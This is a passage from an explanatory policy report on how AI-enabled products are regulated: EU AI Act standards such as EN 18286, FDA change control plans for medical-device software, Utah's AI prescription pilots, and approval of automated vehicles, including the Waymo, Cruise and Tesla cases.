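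The two overlap in subject matter, so the standard is easy to overrate. Article 17 requires a quality system to include risk management and procedures for data and testing, so EN 18286 covers them too. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also lists human oversight and cybersecurity. But a procedure for measuring accuracy does not make a tool accurate, and if the CV tool ranks women too low, its maker cannot use EN 18286 to claim a presumption that its data meet Article 10 or that its accuracy is "appropriate" under Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", which greatly overstates the effect of a presumption about one article.

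Even the presumption of conformity with Article 17 is in some doubt. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17, and Adam Leon Smith wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" confer one. The Commission asked for a standard on Article 17 and has now cited it, so it presumably believes the presumption covers that article too, but a court could disagree.

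EN 18286 may also involve less outside checking than ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary standard. The CV company assesses itself under the Act, so it never has to bring in an outside auditor. If it buys an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an outside auditor visits every year, even though the certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management systems that the standard and Article 17 require. Adopting the international standard could have saved the EU time, and Bisconti and Galisai recommend importing global clauses where possible to reduce the burden on companies that sell in several markets.

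ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, which a company normally relates to its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The CV tool might, for example, wrongly reject some applicants with career breaks. If few of them complain and a repair would be expensive, a company that thinks mainly of its own objectives could record this as a small risk and accept it. Under the Act, it has to consider the harm to the applicants, whether or not they complain.

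The contrast is less sharp in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on individuals, but it leaves the company largely free to decide what to do about them. Adam Leon Smith gives this as another obstacle, since a harmonised standard cannot let a provider choose from a list of controls the way ISO/IEC 42001 does. The Commission's decision therefore seems right, even though it caused a delay. Companies that already hold the ISO certificate do not have to start again, because an annex in the draft of EN 18286 matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

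### Why the other standards are late

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, almost two years before the Commission's first request. The committee missed the deadlines of April and August 2025. The August deadline was hardly realistic, since European Parliament Research dates the updated request to June 2025, only two months before it. JTC 21 did not approve the proposal for EN 18286 until October 2024, seventeen months after the first request.

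In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. These were basic faults, and the drafts were due two months later.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from a draft for public comment to citation by the Commission. CEN-CENELEC's risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), reached the comment stage in May 2026. Its logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), were still drafts in July. If these three move at the same pace, the Commission would cite them between May and July 2027, five to seven months before the rules for listed uses apply. That leaves little time to recover from a failed vote or a critical review, and providers would have to adapt their products in the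 time remaining. Standards for the other requirements, including data and accuracy, were also unfinished in October 2026.

Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of standardising tests for AI. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard needs methods that give consistent results across laboratories, but an AI model can give different outputs for the same input. They propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. For example, a laboratory could run the same 3,000 CVs through the tool ten times and report how much the number of wrongly low scores varies, without expecting every score to be identical.

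Setting the pass mark is harder. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot contain meaningful thresholds, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the tests and sector-specific profiles to set the limits. In its checklist for reviewing standards, however, the Commission asks for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. It will be hard for a general standard to meet these criteria if it lets each provider pick its own threshold.

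Even a complete set of general standards may therefore not specify how much men's and women's scores are allowed to differ. Somebody would have to write a profile for hiring. Until then, the CV company will probably have to choose a figure and defend it, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

### Who writes the standards

These choices affect people's rights, but most of the people who make them are unknown to the public. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Yet private organisations write the standards, and CEN and CENELEC do not publish who employs JTC 21's experts or the minutes of its meetings.

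In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that legislators left the decisive details of the Act to these bodies. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports that by the group's count, 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55% in total.

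The Commission responded by citing a survey that a JTC 21 task group began in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be compatible. Companies alone account for 38% of the campaigners' total, so the majority they report depends on including consultants, some of whom might describe themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot check this, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login and the membership list there omits professional affiliations. The Commission says it has no official statistics.

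Its case for industry's role is reasonable but limited. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests are feasible, and companies will be the main users of the standards. Other interests also hold positions on the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights were also among the roughly 200 participants at the committee's November 2025 meeting.

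Attendance doesn't guarantee influence, though. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, and the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such groups to contribute. A technical background also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 requires providers to address risks to fundamental rights, but its procedures for consulting affected people are in an "informative" annex, which contains guidance but no obligations.

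In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents, and to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rule for those groups would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a good argument against copying the rule, but publishing experts' employers would not exclude anyone. The Commission also argued that drafts have no legal effect until they are cited, and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

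In their own reply, which the Commission attached, CEN and CENELEC cited their internal regulations, which keep working documents within the cooperating bodies but open each finished draft to public comment through the national members before a formal vote. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. The comment period for EN 18286 lasted twelve weeks. One reader of Adam Leon Smith's commentary asked where people outside the CEN process could find the draft, so how to take part was evidently not obvious even to somebody who follows the subject.

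In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the inquiry, which ended on 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies' procedures more transparent.

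The European Ombudsman announced this request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions are not binding and come too late for EN 18286. If the Commission presses for them, they could still affect the standards that JTC 21 has yet to finish. In its February reply, the Commission listed seven officials as observers on the committee, who can advise but not vote.

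## Medical devices in the United States: approving changes in advance

An auditor can certify a maker of scan-reading software to ISO/IEC 42001 without examining any scans. To sell the software in the United States, the maker needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews evidence about the product itself. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to approve some future changes to a device at the same time as the device, based on a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in which the maker describes them.

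### How an AI device gets to market

Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), after a section of the device law. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device that is already lawfully on sale. If there is no predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, and the FDA creates a new category with its own conditions. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a PMA, and "authorise" covers all three.

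An authorisation applies to the device the maker described. A maker with a 510(k) clearance must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in the intended use. The PMA rule is stricter and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

This works tolerably well for an infusion pump that its maker redesigns every few years. The maker of scan-reading software might want to retrain its model every quarter, as hospitals buy new scanners and the mix of patients shifts. Retraining can alter the software's answer on any scan, so the maker will have trouble arguing that the change is insignificant. It can file with the FDA each time or leave the model as it is. If the software misses more tumours on images from a new scanner and the maker has a retrained version that fixes the problem, hospitals keep using the old version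 until the FDA has reviewed the new one.

### What the law allows

The FDA proposed change plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first ones to 2020. Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device law. Under that section, now *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a maker needs no new application for a change consistent with an authorised plan.

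Under the section, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak product authorised on the promise of retraining it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

A competitor that uses FDA-cleared software as its predicate must compare its own product with the original version, even if planned updates have since changed the software. For example, if the original version found 90% of tumours and an update reduced this to 88% in exchange for fewer false alarms, the competitor would have to compare its product with the 90% version. Without this rule, a series of small losses could lower the standard for every later product. The updated version can become a predicate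 only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The guidance does not bind makers. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the current version dates from 18 August 2025. Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same basic test in that version: a change must be on the plan's list, and the maker must carry it out exactly as the plan prescribes.

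The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "We may improve the model" would not be specific enough. For each change, the maker gives the reason and the expected performance, and states whether every hospital will get the same version and whether a person or the software itself will make the update. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance in a group of patients for whom the maker previously had too little data.

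The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker must set the pass marks in the protocol before seeing any results. The maker must also compare the new version with both the last version and the original. Without the comparison to the original, five updates that were each one percentage point less sensitive than the one before could lower sensitivity by five points without any of them failing.

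Test data can also become less reliable with reuse. If a maker tests twenty new models, none of them an improvement, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The FDA therefore asks makers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. If a change fails its test, the maker must record the failure and drop the change, unless it can trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

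In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination. For example, a retrained model that works well on the old scanner may work poorly on a new one, even if the old model works well on both.

The FDA reviews the maker's plan for future changes before it authorises the device, whereas most providers under the EU AI Act approve their own plans. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

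### A patient monitor, before and after retraining

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The maker's plan allows the change if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original.

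The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two points, which makes the lower limit 88%. The retrained model detects 895 of 1,000 episodes in the test data, or 89.5%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 87.5%. The maker cannot release the model on this evidence. If it tests 4,000 episodes and again detects 89.5%, the interval extends down only to about 88.5% and the model passes. The maker can then release it without asking the FDA, provided that it updates the labelling, informs users and keeps the records.

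In the forbidden case, the maker retrains the model in the same way, and its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. But the model can now predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. That requires a new submission, because the plan did not mention prediction or include a method for testing it. Early warning might save lives, but a nurse may respond quite differently to "this patient may become unstable" than to "this patient is unstable", and nobody has tested what happens on the ward when the alarm is a prediction.

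A second example is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary-care providers. Its plan lets the maker add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker may not switch to a heat-sensing camera or offer a version directly to patients, because the plan covers neither. No plan can change a device's intended use, and the FDA thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a change to the stated indications would be safe.

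A change on the list can also fall outside the plan if the maker doesn't follow its protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains the model for a planned group of patients but has to use a different reference standard (the answers treated as correct when judging the model) from the one in its protocol. This change will probably need a new submission. A maker that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway risks seizure of the product or a court order.

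The weak point seems to be that the maker assesses its own updates after authorisation. The FDA does not see the test results before each planned update. When the maker next files for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the earlier updates, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. Much therefore depends on the maker's quality system. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's rules for these systems have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical-device makers. Serious failures in a maker's quality system can block a PMA or, less often, a 510(k) clearance.

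Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has finalised a document on how to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### How authorised devices have done

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. A firm count of those with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is harder to find. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe its PCCP, so a researcher could count them, but only by reading each summary.

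The clinical evidence behind many authorisations is thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. About 56% reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that there had been none. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial. These figures cover the evidence that doctors and hospitals can check, which is probably less than the makers submitted, because a summary can leave out evidence that the FDA saw. A device that only sharpens an image may not need a trial. Still, under a PCCP the maker compares each new version with the original, and a good result is weaker evidence that the new version works if the original's performance was poorly established.

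*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorised devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, and roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

The recalled devices had often lacked clinical validation, but this does not show that more validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, which could reflect haste or the presence of their products in more hospitals. A US recall can be a correction that leaves the device in use, such as a software patch. The early timing of the recalls is more worrying, because it suggests that some faults could have been found before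 release.

Evidence on performance in use is weaker still. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) found adverse-event reports for 36 of 691 devices. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These figures don't establish a good safety record, because errors can go unreported. If software misses a tumour, the patient may be diagnosed a year later at another hospital, and nobody may think to report the software. Hospitals would have to compare the software's answers with later diagnoses to measure how often this happens.

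Some large hospitals check their AI tools themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, but "that's not always happening". The FDA expects a maker with a PCCP to monitor its device as it changes, so these plans could eventually produce better evidence than there is now.

### Devices built on generative models

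As of September 2026, none of the authorised devices used generative AI. The FDA has given a handful of generative products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but is not an authorisation. Two of these products interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. Some generative products can reach patients through TEMPO, an FDA pilot that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data on real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

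On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper's approach would judge risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains a blood test and an agent that changes an insulin dose would therefore face very different demands. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

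The paper models its proposed testing on the way doctors qualify. The maker would first test a device on benchmarks, which are sets of standard questions or cases. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for example with actors who play patients, or by running the software in a hospital without letting its answers affect care. Lenz notes that this is essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also finds a more basic gap, which is that the paper does not discuss how to set criteria for an acceptable output when software can answer the same question in many ways. A maker needs those criteria before it can test anything.

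PCCPs could help with planned changes to these devices, but they are harder to use when another company supplies the model. The device maker may not know what its supplier changed, so it can hardly list the change in advance. It could use one fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it, and repeat its tests before moving to the next. The FDA has also suggested confidential "master files", in which model developers would voluntarily give it information about their models. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

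The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the FDA's device centre has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The trade would also require a reliable way to detect harm in use, which the adverse-event reports do not provide. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, though Covington thinks formal guidance on generative devices may be several steps away.

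### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issues acne prescriptions. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

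The pilot relies on state permission, which differs from an FDA authorisation. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can agree to relax certain state rules for one product. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement or approval of Nolla's use of AI. Nolla must still obtain any federal permission it needs, and its terms of service must not exclude its liability for harm.

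Utah does some checking in advance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience assess each proposal, and the office gets a demonstration or a test version, which it can try to break. But much of the evidence comes from patients who are already receiving prescriptions. Under a PCCP, a new version has to meet its pass marks before anyone relies on it, whereas the system in Utah starts work under full supervision, which loosens as the number of patients grows.

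For the first 100 patients this is arguably safer than a PCCP, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. After that, a reviewer finds a mistake only once the patient has the prescription. Even if physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could be about 3%, and after 500 clean cases it could still be 0.6%. If one patient in 200 has a condition that makes the usual cream unsafe, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it, so the closest supervision could end before the system has handled such a case. For acne creams, most errors will probably be minor and reversible, which makes this a sensible place to start, but the same thresholds would be much harder to defend for blood thinners.

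An earlier Utah pilot lets the company Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April 2026, about three months after the pilot began, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter recommending this. Nolla's pilot goes further because no clinician has previously prescribed the treatment.

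Nolla must follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Whether Nolla can replace the underlying model without an amendment therefore depends on how precisely the proposal describes the system. The agreement also provides for reports to the state and lets auditors the office has vetted examine patient data with the names removed.

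## Automated vehicles: type approval and software updates

Unlike Utah's agreement with Nolla, which covers one AI system in one state, a vehicle approval can cover every car of a given design. The maker can change how all those cars drive by sending out new software overnight, so since 2021 UN rules have covered how carmakers manage updates as well as the cars themselves.

### Approval in Europe, declaration in the United States

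In the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. It chooses an approval authority in a member state and submits its design. The authority, or a laboratory it has appointed, examines the documents and tests a few samples. If they pass, the approval covers every vehicle of that type. The maker declares that each car it builds matches the approved design, and the authority checks this from time to time. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for complete vehicles and components, including driver-assistance systems.

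Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations under a 1958 agreement, whose parties accept one another's approvals. EU law uses these regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules, according to the European Commission (2025). The AI Act's requirements can apply to vehicles only through such sectoral rules.

In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which Americans call self-certification and ISO/IEC calls a first-party declaration. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some cars already on sale, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" has been on sale in the United States since the end of 2020, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*,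 but only became available to Dutch drivers in April 2026. The American regulator gets evidence from real traffic much earlier, but other road users bear the risk while it collects that evidence.

### Lane keeping and software updates

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The driver may stop watching the road while the system is active but must take over when it signals them to. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

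The regulation sets numerical pass marks. In one test, another car cuts in ahead. Under the original text, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows the system 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². If the automated car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster than the other, it must avoid a collision after any cut-in that leaves more than about 1.2 seconds. Regulators could write such a rule because motorways have no crossings and, normally, no pedestrians. It would be much harder to write a formula for streets where a child might step off the kerb.

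Regulation 156, which covers software updates, came into force in the same month. Before approving a vehicle, the authority audits the maker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts three years. The maker must be able to trace which software is in which vehicle, work out which approved functions an update could affect, and test the update before release. The certificate resembles the management-system certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, but a maker cannot get its vehicle approved without it.

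An identifier called the RXSWIN links the software to the approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so R157SWIN identifies the software relevant to lane keeping. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and compare it with the approval documents. Suppose a maker sends out three updates. The first changes the music player and has no effect on any approval. The second corrects a lane-keeping fault without changing anything the authority approved, so the maker records the update and keeps the same identifier. The third raises the lane-keeping system's top speed from 60 to 130 km/h, so the maker has to ask the authority to extend the approval, and the identifier changes.

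Manufacturers classify their own updates, so a misclassification may go unnoticed until the next audit or an accident. Two cars with the same software identifier can also run different code, because the identifier changes only when the type approval changes.

### The new regulation on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the draft regulation, numbered 185, will take effect around the end of January 2027. It covers vehicles including cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The EU has had its own approval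 rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, 2022).

Regulation 185 applies to systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some conditions, and to systems that need no driver (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). Such a system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver" and pose no unreasonable risk. When the drafts came before the forum in March, the drafting group's co-chair explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from use than on pass/fail tests.

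A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. (Developers of AI models have begun to borrow the method.) The maker might claim, for example, that the car avoids pedestrians who step out from between parked cars whenever a careful driver could. To support this, the maker would have to show how early the sensors detect a person, how quickly the car brakes, and what happens in rain or at night. Some of the evidence would come from simulation, so the maker would also have to show that its simulator is realistic. If it has compared simulated braking with real braking only on dry roads, the safety case lacks evidence that the simulator is accurate on wet ones.

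The authority also audits the maker's safety management. It might check who can stop a release and whether engineers acted on the last ten incident reports. Testers then check on a track and on public roads whether the car behaves as described in the safety case. They can repeat a dangerous event with a dummy on the track, while road tests expose the car to unplanned events. After approval, the maker must monitor the vehicles in use and report on their safety, because new evidence may undermine a claim that looked sound before the sale.

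This seems a sensible design for a product that no finite list of tests can cover, but much depends on the assessor, since two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the parallel text for countries outside the 1958 system, such as the United States, sets no single performance threshold either. China plans national rules with more detailed provisions. The motoring federation FIA regards the two texts as a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

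The drafters are already working on a second phase. Proposals from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. A bad software update can reach every car in the same week, unlike a faulty brake pipe, which usually fails in one car at a time.

### How many miles would be enough

Counting deaths on the road is a slow way to test whether automated vehicles are as safe as human drivers. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how long it would take. US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death before its maker could say with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25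 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If their true fatality rate is 20% lower, RAND estimates that demonstrating the difference would take about 11 billion miles of driving, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

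Minor crashes are much more common, so a maker can measure them sooner. RAND's figure of 275 million miles falls to 1.6 million for crashes reported to the police. But a low crash rate does not establish a low death rate, because a car could reliably avoid bumps in slow traffic and still fail to recognise a lorry lying across a motorway.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same for the whole distance. No maker would leave its software unchanged for twelve years, nor should it if it knows of a fault. After each update, somebody has to judge how much the miles driven before it still count, which requires an argument about what changed. That is one reason for a safety case. Another is that a fleet big enough to drive 275 million miles is already in ordinary use, so the mileage evidence comes too late for the first approval.

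### What the fleets have shown

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has come closest to RAND's distance of 275 million miles. By the end of September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, 31 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace, a fleet would cover RAND's distance in a little over two years, so distance is no longer the obstacle it was in 2016.

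Waymo estimates that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence, though it comes from the company and applies only to the places where Waymo operates. There are still too few deaths to show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers in fatal crashes. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. Two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo car, and in both crashes another vehicle had run into it from behind.

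Good average performance can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses whose warning lights were on. Waymo had sent out a correction in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after that.

A collision in January 2026 shows that the result of comparing an automated car with a human driver can depend heavily on which driver is chosen. A child ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. That comparison is fair if the driver had approached at the same speed, but Regulation 185 uses a careful driver as its standard, and a careful driver might have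 driven more slowly past a school while parents were dropping off children.

### Cruise in California

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive on public roads and another from its Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. To get the DMV's permit, a maker described the roads, speeds and weather its cars could handle, summarised its tests, and certified that it was satisfied the cars were safe. The DMV reviewed the application but relied on the maker's own testing. A maker had to apply for an amendment to go beyond those roads or speeds, but generally not to make ordinary software updates within the limits.

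On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV received the full recording only ten days later, after learning of the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had meant to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that nobody in the meeting mentioned the dragging. In both accounts, the regulator depended on the company to tell it what had happened. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect, because it considered the cars unsafe and because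 Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then. At the estimated rates, the chance of seeing no such collision in 5 million miles was between 61% and 95%, so another 5 million miles of road testing would probably have missed the fault. A reviewer could have found it more easily by asking what the car does after a collision when it doesn't know where the other person is.

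The update did not restore Cruise's permits, because it could not resolve the DMV's complaint about the company's honesty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained permission to run cars without drivers.

### Tesla in the Netherlands

RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes in cities and on motorways. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road and remains legally responsible. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the new framework leaves out assisted driving, so Regulation 185 will not apply to FSD Supervised.

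Tesla used two legal routes: UN Regulation 171, which deals with driver assistance, and exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. Its documents covered more than 400 requirements across the two, according to Electrek (2026). Article 39 lets a national authority approve new technology that existing rules do not allow, if the maker shows at least an equivalent level of safety. Such an approval is provisional and at first valid only in that country, though other member states may recognise it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system seemed to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171.

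RDW knew much more about Tesla's system than the DMV had known about Cruise's. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that lasted over eighteen months and included more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe, and compared test cars with recent Teslas without it. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the statistical analysis.

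The testing was serious, but its 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) fall short of RAND's minimum even for ordinary crashes. The comparison is also weaker if the people in the test cars were more alert than ordinary owners would be, because the system's safety depends on its driver. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle assessor, told WardsAuto that long periods without an intervention can give drivers a false sense of security, which makes it hard for them to take over. Tesla's cars track the driver's eyes and give warnings, which RDW treats as a central safeguard. In April, RDW described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of this monitoring. By June, it was calling the system "at least as safe", which is more defensible.

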